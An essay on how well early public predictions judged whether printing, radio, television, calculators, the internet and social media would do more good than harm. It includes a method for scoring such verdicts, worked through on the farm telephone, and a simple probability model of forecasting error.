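# How well people have predicted whether a major new technology would do more good than harm

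## The question and the six technologies

People tend to judge a major technology in public while it is still new. When printing, radio, television, pocket calculators, the internet and social media arrived, teachers, clergymen, journalists and company presidents predicted what each would do to learning, politics and family life. Many of them also said whether society would be better or worse off. Historians and social scientists have since measured many of the effects, so it is possible to check how often the predictions came true and what reasoning led to the accurate ones.

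Two predictions that David Sarnoff made about television in 1939 illustrate the material. He was president of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which had spent years and millions of dollars developing television and was about to put sets on sale. In April, when he dedicated RCA's building at the New York World's Fair, he said the new art shone "like a torch of hope in a troubled world". He went further in the *Journal of Applied Physics* in July, arguing that radio had already made opera and symphonies familiar to people who had never heard them, and that television could do the same for drama, dance, painting and sculpture. Together with more schooling, it might bring Americans to "the highest general cultural level of any people" in history. RCA reprinted both texts in Sarnoff's *Pioneering in Television* (1946).

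Eleven years later Daniel Marsh, the president of Boston University, told his graduating students that if the television craze continued with programs at their present level, the country was "destined to have a nation of morons". Time's *Radio* column reported the speech alongside a survey of television's effects by Joseph Barlow, a school principal in a suburb of Baltimore. His results seemed to show closer families, fewer street accidents among children and better-behaved adolescents.

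Sarnoff and Marsh disagreed about how television would affect the nation's mind, and they reasoned from different evidence. Sarnoff had almost no viewers to observe. EBSCO's *American Television Debuts at the World's Fair* puts sales around the time of the fair at about a hundred sets, most of them to executives of RCA and its broadcasting arm, NBC. He therefore argued from what radio had done and what television stations could broadcast. Marsh argued from what stations were already broadcasting, when about 3.9 million American households had a set, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Households With Sets*. Because Sarnoff's hopes depended on "proper use" of the medium and Marsh's fears on programs staying as they were, it is harder to say that either man was simply wrong.

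Sarnoff had sets to sell. People who predict the effects of a new technology often hope to profit from it, according to an excerpt from a book by Janna Quitney Anderson in Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*, while many others believe that society will choose better if it can see the effects coming. A commercial motive is a reason to check a prediction carefully, but it doesn't make the prediction false.

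The question matters now because people cite these older cases when they argue about artificial intelligence. Some do it to calm fears. The College Board, the American organization that runs the SAT exam, has republished *Living in a Mathematical World* (1991), a defense of calculators in mathematics classes, with a new introduction about the panic among teachers and parents after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Others cite social media as a case where early warnings deserved more attention than they got. Both sides rely on a belief about how past predictions turned out, which can be checked, though people dispute how much past predictions can teach us about AI.

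### Sign, size and component claims

Sarnoff and Marsh were estimating, at least by implication, television's *net social effect*, which is all of its benefits to society minus all of its harms, compared with a world without it. Most of the difficulty is in that comparison. Without television, families in 1950 would still have had radio serials, cinemas and picture magazines. An hour of television comedy probably changed little if it replaced an hour of radio comedy, but it may have changed more if it replaced homework or sleep.

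An *early verdict* is a public judgment of a technology's social effects made before most of those effects can be observed. Sarnoff's 1939 article is about as early as a verdict can be. A historian looking back on television in 2000 would not be giving an early verdict, because the evidence was available by then.

Early verdicts contain several kinds of claim, and a person can be right about one and wrong about another. A *sign claim* is a claim that the effects will be good or bad on balance. Sarnoff's "torch of hope" is a clear example.

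A *size claim* is a claim that a technology will matter a great deal, or hardly at all, regardless of whether its effects are good or bad. The essayist E. B. White made one in Harper's magazine in 1938, which Teachout (2019) reproduces in *Almanac*. White was quite sure that "we shall stand or fall by television". He expected either an unbearable disturbance of the general peace or "a saving radiance in the sky", and he declined to say which. His claim would be right if television became enormously important, whether it saved the world or ruined it.

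A *component claim* is a claim about one particular effect, such as less reading or more trade. These claims are the easiest to test, since somebody usually keeps the numbers. In 1931, for example, Sarnoff told the film industry not to worry, because television in the home "will not displace the motion picture in the theatre". He argued that people are gregarious and would keep going out to share the emotions of a crowd and to see artists in the flesh. By 1950 the Council of Motion Picture Organizations was reporting that 580 of 19,311 American cinemas, about 3 percent, had closed in six months, and it admitted that television was a factor. The closures weaken Sarnoff's claim but don't refute it, because the great majority of cinemas were still open and he had never promised that none would close.

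The kinds of claim are easy to confuse. Marsh's sentence, read strictly, is a component claim about intelligence. Nobody who heard it would have thought he considered television good on balance, but he didn't say it was bad on balance either, so anyone who scores him on that question is inferring his answer. Sarnoff's July article is glowing overall, but it passes on a warning from social scientists that television would make propaganda more powerful, and it points to the European dictatorships that had used radio to change what whole populations professed to believe. A hopeful verdict can include a prediction of harm, and that prediction may be the part that comes true.

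People who agree on all of a technology's effects can still disagree about whether it does more good than harm, because they must also judge how much each effect matters. Besides closer families and fewer street accidents, for example, Barlow found that television had reduced moviegoing, radio listening and "idle conversation", and had sped up housework, as wives hurried to get to their sets. Even if all these findings were accurate, a reader would still have to decide whether less idle conversation is a gain or a loss, and how to weigh it against fewer street accidents.

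### Which of the six are general-purpose technologies

Economists call a technology that changes most of an economy a *general-purpose technology*. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992, published in the Journal of Econometrics in 1995) gives three criteria: the technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the fields that adopt it. Electricity is the standard example. It spread from lamps and streetcars into nearly every factory and home, became more efficient for decades, and made washing machines and computers possible.

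The internet plausibly meets all three criteria. The National Science Board, a US government body that reports on science, lists it alongside steam engines and electricity in *General Purpose Technologies* (2018). Printing is a less clear case. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, offer a narrow definition, which requires a technology to have many uses, and a broad one, which requires only that most of the economy use it. The printing press meets only the broad definition, because it does a single job, copying text and images, for a very wide range of customers. They prefer the broad definition, partly because a narrow one leaves theorists with only two or three cases in all of history. Some economists accept only steam, electricity and, with more doubt, information technology, which excludes printing.

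Radio, television and social media are mass media. They reached almost everyone and improved a great deal, but most of their users wanted the same few things from them, chiefly entertainment, news and company. The case for calling them general-purpose technologies is weakest on the third criterion, though it has some support. Sarnoff's 1939 article discusses at length the by-products of television research, including uses for the new camera tubes and amplifiers in navigation through fog, metallurgy, national defense and factory control. But it seems fairer to credit those inventions to electronics in general than to broadcasting. Bekar and colleagues similarly treat social media as something that modern information and communication technologies made possible.

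The pocket calculator is a narrow tool for arithmetic. One of the tests that Bekar and colleagues add is that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes, which excludes the felt-tip pen. The calculator would fail this test too, since pencils, slide rules and computers can all do its work. It is among the six because researchers could run controlled studies of it, giving calculators to one group of students and not to another. By 1986 there were enough of these studies for an analysis that pooled seventy-nine research reports. Nobody could run such a trial on printing, and for television and the internet researchers have mostly had to rely on accidental differences in when people gained access.

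So only two of the six are even plausibly general-purpose technologies, the class that economists consider most transformative. That limits what we can learn from the other four about a new general-purpose technology, but it has less bearing on whether their social effects were large. Bekar and colleagues count the laser as a general-purpose technology, used everywhere from hospitals to shop counters, but point out that it fitted into the existing economy without much disruption. Television doesn't qualify by the same test, yet it changed how most American families spent their evenings.

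Early judges also had no reliable way to know which class a new device would fall into. Bekar and colleagues note that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but that there was no obvious moment when it changed. They say the internet's becoming one was a surprise. Someone who made a modest claim about the size of either technology's effects in its first years may well have been accurately describing the crude version that then existed.

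### Dates

No technology comes into mass use on a single date, so the table gives the best available counts. The radio and television counts are Census Bureau estimates of households with sets. The internet counts come from the surveys in Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026), and the social media counts come from an older Pew fact sheet. The calculator dates come from the Computer History Museum's *From Desktops to Handhelds*, and the calculator sales figure comes from a mid-1970s article in Time. Invention dates are partly a matter of convention because each technology had many precursors.

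| Technology | Invention | Mass use | Verdicts taken from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing with movable type (Europe) | About 1450 | Presses in much of Europe by 1500 | 15th and 16th centuries |
| Radio | 1896 | US households with a set: 60,000 in 1922, 28.5 million in 1940 | 1920s and 1930s |
| Television | 1927 | US households with a set: 8,000 in 1946, 45.8 million in 1960 | 1930s to early 1960s |
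| Pocket calculator | 1967 | About 12 million sold in 1974 | 1970s and 1980s |
| Internet | 1969 (first network); 1991 (public World Wide Web) | US adults online: 52% in 2000, 97% in 2026 | 1990s |
| Social media | Late 1990s | US adults using it: 5% in early 2005, about half by 2011 | 2000s and 2010s |

Radio and the internet spread unevenly, which national totals conceal. In the 1930 American census, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications, half of urban families but only 21 percent of farm families owned a radio, and the share of homes with one ranged from 63 percent in New Jersey to 5 percent in Mississippi. Radio spread later in Germany. *Radio Use in Germany, 1929-1941*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives the share of households with a set as 17 percent in 1929, 25 percent in 1933 and 65 percent in 1941, so most of the growth came under the Nazi government.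 Internet use varied by age instead of by region. In 2000, 70 percent of American adults under 30 were online, compared with 14 percent of those aged 65 or over. People who judged a technology in its early years were often generalizing from the part of the population they lived among.

Price affected when calculators reached schools. The first mass-market handheld model cost $245 in 1971, which was too much for schools to buy them for whole classrooms, but similar machines sold for about $10 within a decade. Time reported that simple models costing less than $20 were already entering the primary grades by the mid-1970s. The argument over calculators in schools began in earnest at roughly the same time.

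Some of the periods in the last column run well past the start of mass use. Television was in most American homes by 1960, but the first children to grow up with it were still at school, so any judgment about its effects on them was still a forecast. The lag was longer for printing, because most Europeans could not read and its effects on religion and science took generations to develop. Social media left much less time for forecasts. The share of American adults using it rose from 5 percent to half in about six years, and Pew Research Center's *Social Media Usage* (2015) put the share at 65 percent by 2015. Critics and enthusiasts were still writing their first verdicts when social media was already in wide use, and researchers have had only a few years since then to find out who was right.

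## How to score an early verdict

Scoring an early verdict fairly takes five steps. The scorer collects verdicts without regard to how they turned out, restates each one as a claim that could be false, decides what to compare the outcome with, finds the best evidence, and fills in a scoring sheet. The telephone is a good practice case. Its effects have had well over a century to appear, a scholar has already gathered the early predictions about it, and a mistake in scoring it won't distort the results for the six technologies, since it isn't one of them.

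### Collecting verdicts

Most people meet old predictions in lists of famous mistakes. A typical list, in Caslon Analytics' *forecasting*, a page in an online guide to digital issues, includes the film producer Darryl Zanuck's remark in 1946 that people would soon tire of staring at a plywood box every night, and the businessman Alan Sugar's forecast in February 2005 that the iPod would be dead by the next Christmas. Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky filled a book, *The Experts Speak*, with similar material. Such lists can't show how often people predict badly, because their compilers picked the entries for being wrong. Most of the entries also concern whether a device would work or sell. Zanuck predicted that people would lose interest in television, but expressed no view on whether it would be good for anyone.

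Some of the famous quotations are also false. Charles Duell of the US patent office supposedly said in 1899 that everything that could be invented had been invented, but Caslon Analytics notes that Samuel Sass debunked the story in the Skeptical Inquirer. IBM disputes the story that its head, Thomas Watson, predicted a market for five computers. IBM says this is a garbled version of what Thomas Watson Jr. told the annual meeting in 1953, which was that the company had shown the plans for one machine to about 20 organizations, expecting five orders, and received 18.

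Some quotations about the telephone are also doubtful. President Rutherford Hayes supposedly told Alexander Graham Bell in 1876 that the invention was amazing but that nobody would ever want to use it. Hayes did not become president until 1877. Caslon Analytics and a telephone history hosted by Elon University, from a book by Janna Quitney Anderson, give the remark in different words, and neither cites a source. The Elon history also includes a report in which a Western Union committee calls the telephone "hardly more than a toy", with a caution that some people believe the report is apocryphal.

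People who repeat a genuine quotation can drop the argument behind it. In Caslon Analytics' list, Sir William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, says in 1878 that Americans need the telephone but the British have plenty of messenger boys. In the longer version at Elon University, he argues that a shortage of servants had pushed Americans toward such devices, while Britain had "a superabundance of messengers, errand boys and things of that kind". His argument was about the supply of labor in the two countries, and it may well have been accurate at the time.

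Surviving documents are also a biased sample, because the companies that succeeded kept the archives. *Telephomania* (John, 2005) describes one tradition in telephone history as triumphalist because it takes the viewpoint of the leaders of AT&T, which grew out of Bell's company and dominated American telephone service for most of a century. A scorer who relied on that tradition would find many of the company's hopes but few of its customers' complaints. The sociologist Claude Fischer drew on a wider range of papers for *Technology's Retreat* (1987), his study of farm telephones. He cited AT&T's archive in New York and manuscripts at the Museum of Independent Telephony in Abilene, Kansas, including the history of a small mutual company.

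The best model for collecting verdicts is *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool. He gathered 186 predictions spanning 65 years, stopping when a significant number of American homes had telephones, a point he called technology maturity. Book and Frontani reused his procedure for the early internet and describe it in *Forecasting the Internet*. The researcher records who made each prediction, which field of life it concerned, and which of four types of statement it was. The table lists the types, with examples from Elon University's history sorted into them as illustrations.

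| Type | Form of the statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | People will use the telephone in manner x | Kate Field, a writer who knew Bell, in 1878: two people hundreds of miles apart will see each other as they talk |
| B | People will use the telephone in manner x, and society will change in manner y | John Carty, AT&T's chief engineer: a world telephone system will require a common language and join all peoples in one brotherhood |
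| C | With wide use of the telephone, society will change in manner x | An anonymous fear: the art of writing will decline |
| D | Other propositions | Preece: America needs the telephone more than Britain does |

Pool's method protects against cherry-picking because the researcher fixes the period first and then records dull predictions along with striking ones. It also makes clear which predictions bear on social effects. Types B and C do, and type A usually doesn't. None of the four types covers whether the person thought the telephone would be good on balance, so a scorer has to ask that separately. Because the sorting involves judgment, it's worth having two people do it independently, as Book and Frontani did.

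Even with this method, the collected verdicts are biased because they come from people with a platform, many of whom had something to sell or defend. Book and Frontani cite a study in which high school seniors anticipated the success of technologies as well as industry experts and academics did, but newspapers don't publish high school students' forecasts.

A scorer who wants to compare hopes with fears also needs a fair number of each. Pool found that people expected the telephone to foster world peace and relieve loneliness, but also to help criminals and take business from the postal service. However, an equal number of hopeful and fearful verdicts on one technology will score 50 percent as a group, regardless of anyone's skill. If the technology did more good than harm, for example, ten hopeful verdicts would all be right on balance and ten fearful ones would all be wrong. For a single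 technology, it is more informative to check whether the particular changes people predicted happened. Scoring hopeful and fearful verdicts on balance requires several technologies with different outcomes.

### Restating the claim

Many verdicts are too vague to be proved wrong, which is why Book and Frontani declined to grade their internet predictions. J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, correctly predicted in 1968 that networks would carry pictures and text almost as universally as voices. But on the consequences he wrote, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess", as The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) recounts. A scorer can credit Pierce's prediction about use, but he made no prediction about social effects to score.

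To restate a verdict, the scorer writes down what will change, in which direction, for whom, and by when. Carty wrote that "someday" the telephone would let the world hear a great voice proclaiming peace on earth. He gave no date, so nobody can prove him wrong. A scorer might restate his claim as "countries linked by telephone will fight each other less by 1950". The two world wars are strong evidence against that version. Because the scorer chose the deadline, the scorer should record it and apply similar deadlines to everyone's predictions.

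Conditions such as Sarnoff's "proper use" have to survive the restatement, because a prediction whose condition failed was never put to the test.

Words may also have changed their meaning. We think of the telephone as a device for two-way conversation, but many people in the late 19th century expected it to be used for what we now call broadcasting. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* describes a telephone newspaper that the entrepreneur Theodore Puskas established in Hungary in 1893. It eventually offered more than six thousand subscribers news, stock prices and reports from parliament, with theater and concerts in the evening. One contemporary wrote that this "Pleasure Telephone" opened "a vista of infinite charm". Radio later replaced this use of the telephone. Somebody who predicted in 1893 that families would hear concerts at home by telephone was therefore right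 about the concerts but wrong about the technology, so a scorer needs to check separately whether a predicted change happened and whether it happened for the predicted reason.

### Choosing the comparison, the date and the people

An outcome can be scored as good or bad depending on the counterfactual, the time horizon, and whose welfare and values count. It's best to choose these before looking at the evidence.

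The counterfactual matters because a new technology usually replaces something. According to Elon University's history, telephone calls came to replace unexpected visits from relatives and neighbors. Suppose a widow living alone gets 5 units of pleasure from a call and 8 from a visit. A call leaves her 5 units better off if she would otherwise have spent the evening in silence, but 3 units worse off if it replaces a visit from her sister.

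Her case also shows that the score depends on the scorer's values. The Elon University history describes the unexpected visits as "intrusions on domestic seclusion", so it treats their decline as a gain in privacy. Someone who values company more would count it as a loss.

The time horizon can also reverse a result. In September 1879 The Spectator, a British weekly, reported that a bystander at a demonstration had said the telephone would make the telegraph "as obsolete as the Birmingham stage-coach". The magazine's writer doubted that the change would go quite so far. The writer was right for decades, but the telegraph eventually did become obsolete, as the bystander had predicted, although radio also contributed to its decline.

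The hardest choice is often whose welfare to count. Telephone companies once employed young women to connect calls by hand, and later replaced most of them with automatic switches. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) found that the change did not reduce overall employment among later generations of young women, because clerical and service jobs grew. But a decade later, the former operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or no longer working. A scorer who counts only the operators will call automatic switching harmful. One who counts all young women might call its effect on employment neutral, and one who also counts the callers may well call it good.

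If a verdict names a group or deadline, the scorer should use it. Otherwise, a sensible default is to count everyone in the society equally and look about a generation ahead, or as far as the evidence goes for a newer technology. The scorer should then try other reasonable groups and time spans. If changing either one switches the result between net good and net harm, the verdict on balance is undecided.

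### Finding the evidence

The main difficulty is separating a technology's effects from everything else happening at the time. A natural experiment does this by comparing places that got the technology at different times for reasons that have little to do with the outcome. Feigenbaum and Gross could study telephone operators this way because American cities adopted automatic switching in different years. The method is weak at detecting effects that reach every place at once. If automatic switching made calls cheaper nationwide, a comparison between cities would miss that gain.

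Comparing early and late adopters also fails if the early adopters were different to begin with. In Bavaria, according to *Market Access and Information Technology Adoption*, the telephone was at first mainly a local convenience for towns and reached rural places later. Population and local demand mattered more to its spread than links between cities, which accounted for only 4 percent of lines. Comparing early and late adopters there would largely mean comparing big towns with small ones.

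A randomized trial solves that problem by letting chance decide who gets the technology. Nobody ran one when the telephone was new, but researchers have run them on mobile phones. In *The economic impact of mobile phone ownership*, Roessler, Carroll and colleagues found that giving smartphones to women in Tanzania raised their households' annual consumption per person by 20 percent over thirteen months, compared with a control group. By the end only 34 percent of the smartphone group still had the handsets, so the effect of keeping one was probably larger. The trial is strong evidence that a phone helped these households, but much weaker evidence about how phones affected Tanzania as a whole, because the women joined an existing network and the study could not compare the country with one that had no phones.

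Researchers can randomize whole communities to get closer to that comparison. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Getting Connected* describes a trial of 14 sites and 2,500 households in the northern Philippines. Some sites received a cell tower and free SIM cards, and others did not. Many residents already owned mobile phones, which they used mostly for games and music, but they had to travel for several hours to place a call. This design lets researchers study effects on social ties, migration and market prices, which a trial that gives phones to scattered individuals would tend to miss. But with only 14 sites, one unusual village could change the result, and even the sites without a tower were in a country that otherwise had coverage.

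Willingness to pay is another kind of evidence. If people would pay $30 a month for a service that costs them $10, an economist can say that it makes them about $20 a month better off. The calculation is harder for telephones, because each phone is worth more when friends and relatives have one too. In *The Adoption of Network Goods*, Björkegren dealt with this by using data on nearly every mobile subscriber in Rwanda over four and a half years and treating a phone's value as coming from the calls its owner went on to make. Such estimates cover users' benefits well, but they leave out harm to other people, such as households that get unwanted sales calls. They also give rich people more weight, because rich people can pay more, and they can mislead when people buy something mainly to avoid being the only one without it.

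Surveys of users can measure things that have no price, such as loneliness, but they usually miss people who stopped using the technology, and people remember the past imperfectly. Repeated surveys of the general population avoid the first problem. Fischer reported in Boston Review that several decades of such surveys show no epidemic of loneliness among Americans, or even a meaningful trend. This is a useful check on predictions that social life would collapse, but it can't show what any one technology did, because harm from television and benefits from cheaper telephone calls might have canceled out.

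None of these methods measures a net social effect directly, so the scorer has to combine partial estimates, guess at the effects nobody has measured, and put them all on one scale.

### Filling in the scoring sheet

The scoring sheet has one row for each predicted change and three questions. Did the change happen? Did it happen for the stated reason? Was the overall judgment right? The possible answers are yes, no and undecided.

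If the predicted change never came, the answer about the reason is also no. If the person neither stated nor clearly implied a judgment on balance, the answer to that question is undecided, as it should be for Marsh's remark about morons. A verdict with two predictions gets two rows, but its judgment on balance counts once, so that people who made more predictions don't count more in the totals. Any percentage should appear with the number of undecided answers, because three hits and one miss are much less impressive if twenty other predictions couldn't be settled.

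### The farm telephone

*Telephones on Farms*, a December 30, 1902, article by a writer for the Farmers' Voice, shows how the steps work together. The writer argued that isolation drove young men from the farm to the town "in perhaps nine cases out of ten". The writer saw a widespread movement back to the farm and credited it largely to inventions that were ending this isolation, the farmer's telephone among the first. The writer also considered the telephone good business, citing a Wisconsin farmer who had paid $19 for his and recovered the cost many times over with one or two sales on the Chicago market.

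The article is in a set of documents for teaching history in Iowa, so nobody chose it as a famous blunder. Its view wasn't unusual, either. The Brooklyn Daily Eagle made the same claim about farm loneliness in an August 1901 article that Afflictor reprints, and Cassier's Magazine (1907) later reported that farm lines were "working a revolution in rural life". In Pool's scheme, the Iowa article is a type B statement because it describes both a use and a social change.

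The article can be restated as two predictions and a clear judgment. The predictions are that farm families would be less isolated than they would have been without the telephone, and that young people would stay on the farms or return to them. The judgment is that the telephone was good for farm families.

The counterfactual is a farm without a telephone but with everything else that was arriving. The Eagle said that rural mail delivery had already reduced loneliness considerably, the Farmers' Voice writer mentioned the trolley, and cars soon followed. The verdict can be judged on effects up to 1940, because a claim about where young people settle takes time to test. The score covers farm families, the group the writer was discussing, and counts talk with neighbors as a gain, as the writer did.

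The evidence on isolation mostly supports the prediction. Fischer wrote in Boston Review that rough evidence points to a general long-run decline in isolation. His book *America Calling* (1992) examined three California communities in the early twentieth century, and according to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, the telephone relieved the loneliness and boredom of rural life. Cassier's Magazine described neighbors holding musical evenings over the line, and a central office that rang everyone at around seven o'clock to give the time, the weather, the news and the prices of wheat and eggs. A scorer has to be careful with general histories, because some later writers simply repeated the early commentary about lonely farm wives. Citing them would use the prediction as evidence for itself.

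It is less certain that the telephone made farm life less isolated. *Technology's Retreat* found that a million fewer American farms had telephones in 1940 than in 1920, and that at least a third of the farm homes that once had one had lost it. According to Indiana Public Media, two-thirds of Indiana farmhouses had service in 1920, 45 percent in 1940 and 66 percent in 1948. Many farmers had built their own small systems, and the service was far worse than in town. If farm life kept becoming less isolated while farms were losing telephones, something other than the telephone must have been reducing the isolation. A scorer who looked only at evidence up to 1920 would have found it much easier to credit the telephone.

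The migration prediction failed. Americans went on leaving farms throughout the century, with or without telephones.

| Predicted change | Did it come? | For the stated reason? | Judgment on balance right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm families less isolated | Yes | Undecided | Yes |
| Young people stay on farms or return | No | No | Same verdict, counted once |

The "yes" on balance rests mainly on what farmers did. They paid for telephones, cut poles and strung wire themselves, and they could disconnect the service if they found it a poor bargain. But neighbors on a shared line could listen in on one another, and some families probably gave up a telephone they valued because they could no longer afford it. These harms seem small by comparison, but this judgment covers only farm families. To judge the whole country, the scorer would also have to weigh the telephone's effects on cities, businesses,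 crime and war, and the evidence above would not settle that question.

### Why the sign is harder to predict than the parts

Forecasters have been better at predicting new machines than at predicting their consequences. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed technical forecasts from 1967 and found that those about computers and communication were about 80 percent correct, while those in all other fields were less than about 50 percent correct. The historian Jill Lepore, quoted in The Frailest Thing, looked back at forecasts from 1968 and concluded that most of the expected machines had arrived, but that most had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated". Whether a technology will do more good than harm is harder still to predict, because it depends on what the consequences are, how large they are and how much each one matters.

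A simple model shows how much harder this makes it. Let B be the true size of a technology's benefits and H the true size of its harms, in the same units. A forecaster estimates both. Assume that her errors are normally distributed (they follow a bell curve), average zero, and are independent, so that a mistake about the benefits is unrelated to a mistake about the harms. Let σB and σH be the standard deviations of the two errors, which measure how widely her estimates scatter around the truth.

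Her estimate of the net effect is her estimate of B minus her estimate of H. Independent errors add up in squares, so the error in the net effect has a standard deviation of √(σB² + σH²), which is larger than either error alone. She gets the sign wrong only if this error is large enough to push her estimate past zero. Her chance of getting it right is therefore

Φ(|B − H| / √(σB² + σH²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its average. Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(1) is about 84 percent and Φ(2) is about 98 percent.

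Suppose that a technology's benefits are 110, its harms are 100, and a forecaster predicts each with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 30. The difference is 10 and the combined error is about 42, so her chance of correctly predicting that the benefits will be larger is Φ(0.24), or about 59 percent, which is only a little better than a coin toss. Yet she will correctly predict that there are substantial benefits and substantial harms almost every time. If the benefits are 200 instead, the difference is 100 and her chance rises to about 99 percent, even though her skill is the same.

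In the close case, a forecaster's accuracy improves slowly with skill. To predict correctly nine times out of ten whether the good will outweigh the harm, she would have to cut each error from 30 to about 5.5. I doubt that anyone has forecast the social effects of a major technology that precisely.

The assumption of independent errors matters too. A forecaster who overestimates how many people will adopt a technology will tend to overestimate both its benefits and its harms, and those mistakes partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, her chance in the close case rises from 59 to about 63 percent. An enthusiast is likely to overestimate the benefits and underestimate the harms, so his mistakes add up.

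Enthusiasm can also be mistaken for skill. Suppose an enthusiast's estimates run 20 too high for benefits and 20 too low for harms, on top of the random errors. If the true figures are 110 for benefits and 100 for harms, he correctly predicts more good than harm about 88 percent of the time. If the figures are reversed, he correctly predicts more harm than good about 24 percent of the time. So if most of the technologies in a sample did more good than harm, he will look like an excellent forecaster and a habitual pessimist will look like a poor one, even if neither can tell good technologies from bad.

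The scorer has the same problem as the forecaster, because nobody knows the true B and H even afterward. Pool wrote that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction" (quoted in American Heritage). A historian who estimates benefits of 110 and harms of 100, each with an error of 15, half the forecaster's, still has only about a 68 percent chance of getting the sign right. In a close case like that, the verdict should be scored "undecided", however confident it was.

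## Printing

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450. He cast individual letters in metal, which a printer could arrange into a page, print hundreds of times and reuse for the next page. The Italian scholar Benedetto Brugnoli estimated that twenty men could print more books in a month than a hundred could copy by hand in a year, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing*. Of the six technologies, printing has had by far the longest time to show its effects. People compare the internet, and now AI, to printing, and in one popular account frightened monks and scribes tried to stop printing.

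### Was there a panic?

Filippo de Strata, a Dominican friar and scribe on the Venetian island of Murano, comes close to fitting that story. Between August 1473 and December 1474 he sent the Doge, Nicolò Marcello, a Latin plea to suppress printing. History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing* gives the plea in English. Printers sold love poetry so cheaply, he wrote, that "a young girl reads Ovid to learn sinfulness". He complained that uneducated men were setting up as teachers, that honest scribes were starving, and that the presses were turning Venice into "a city without cash and without a heart". According to Engelsberg Ideas, he also feared that crude Italian Bibles would tempt ignorant people to interpret scripture for themselves.

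Like Sarnoff, Filippo had a personal interest in the matter. He enclosed a book of saints' lives that he had translated and written out by hand, and he hoped for a reward. The Doge took no action against the presses.

Few people went as far as Filippo. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein surveyed five centuries of reactions to printing in *Divine Art, Infernal Machine* (2011). She found "little evidence of absolute rejection" among Gutenberg's contemporaries and immediate successors, and concluded that in Europe "positive responses far outweighed negative ones" (both quoted in Whiki's reading notes, *Eisenstein 2011*). She thought the tales of hostile monks, witchcraft accusations and ruined scribes were baseless. Probably the most famous opponent was Vespasiano da Bisticci, a Florentine manuscript dealer, who responded by closing his shop and writing his memoirs. Delloso (2015), in *Litre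 de stampa son caliginose*, argues that Filippo was the first member of the Church to attack printing, at a time when the Church's leading figures welcomed it.

The surviving record probably understates the hostility because, as Eisenstein points out, supporters of printing controlled the most powerful means of publicity. Filippo's plea survives in a Venetian manuscript. But a widespread panic should also have left traces in law, and Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, reports that regulators and guilds put up almost no barriers to new presses before 1500. Eisenstein's conclusion therefore looks sound for the first fifty years.

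### Hopes and complaints

Enthusiasts made large claims for printing. Giovanni Andrea de Bussi, an Italian bishop who edited classical texts for the press, called it a "holy art" in 1468 and said that even the poorest could now build a library. In 1489 Guiniforte Boccaccino of Pavia ranked the inventors of printing with the people who first worked out how to bake bread. The friar Bernardino da Feltre thought that print had shed so much light that people no longer had an excuse for sin.

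Bishops had a more practical hope, that printing would make worship uniform within each diocese. Every diocese had its own form of worship, but its priests read from handwritten books that differed from one another. Kawohl's *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg* describes how Rudolf of Scherenberg, who ruled Würzburg in southern Germany, first tried sending his clergy printed instructions for correcting their own books. In 1483, 250 copies were still in stock. He had already had the service book itself printed in 1479, with his authority in the foreword. When the diocese of Regensburg printed a missal (the book of texts for the Mass) in 1485, clergymen proofread every copy separately and credited a "divine miracle" when all of them matched. The historian Natalia Nowakowska has found that bishops across Europe promised "unanimity" in worship in their prefaces between 1478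 and 1500. A few threatened fines and excommunication for priests who kept the old books.

Some of the same churchmen also saw a danger in printing. In March 1485 Berthold of Henneberg, the archbishop of Mainz, issued an edict that praised the "divine art of printing" but forbade anyone to translate books into German without a censor's approval. He argued that German was too poor a language to convey the meaning of scripture, and that unlearned men and women could not pick out the true sense. Rudolf had the edict printed so that priests could read it from the pulpit.

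Scholars complained mostly about mistakes in printed books. In 1470, Engelsberg Ideas reports, Niccolò Perotti complained that printers were issuing books so full of errors that they should never have been published. His proposal for checking texts before publication was the first call for press censorship, according to Monfasani's *The First Call for Press Censorship* (1988), and it had nothing to do with religion or morals. Perotti published his own edition of Pliny's *Natural History* in 1473. A rival accused him of corrupting the text in 275 places and cited the four hundred printed copies as evidence.

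Johannes Trithemius, the abbot of Sponheim in Germany, defended scribes without attacking printers. In 1492 he wrote *In Praise of Scribes*, which he sent to a printer. In it, he urged monks to keep copying because it was good for their souls, and because writing on parchment might last a thousand years while a book printed on paper might last two hundred. He was wrong about paper, since libraries still hold many printed books from the fifteenth century.

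After 1517, Lutherans also praised printing. Johan Fourie's *What is an Incunabulum?* quotes Martin Luther calling it "God's highest and ultimate gift of grace" for carrying the Gospel forward. Eisenstein found that people also celebrated printing as a sign that the last days were near and that the Antichrist, by which they meant the pope or the Turk, would soon fall.

Complaints that there were too many books grew as more were printed. In the seventeenth century the English writer Sir Thomas Browne suggested a new bonfire modeled on the burning of the library of Alexandria. Many authors who used the press began by thanking their printers and ended in disgust, Eisenstein writes, and few kept the same opinion of printing all their lives.

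### City growth

Dittmar made the best-known attempt to measure how printing affected prosperity. Nobody has income figures for most cities of the period, so he used population, reasoning that people moved to towns that offered work. He found that cities with a press before 1500 grew 60 percent faster over the next century than otherwise similar cities.

He gives a reason why they might have. Early presses printed textbooks of commercial arithmetic, beginning with one from Treviso in 1478, which taught apprentices to work out interest, profit shares and exchange rates. The first printed account of double-entry bookkeeping followed in 1494. Books were heavy and easily damaged by damp, so people who lived near a press had much better access to them.

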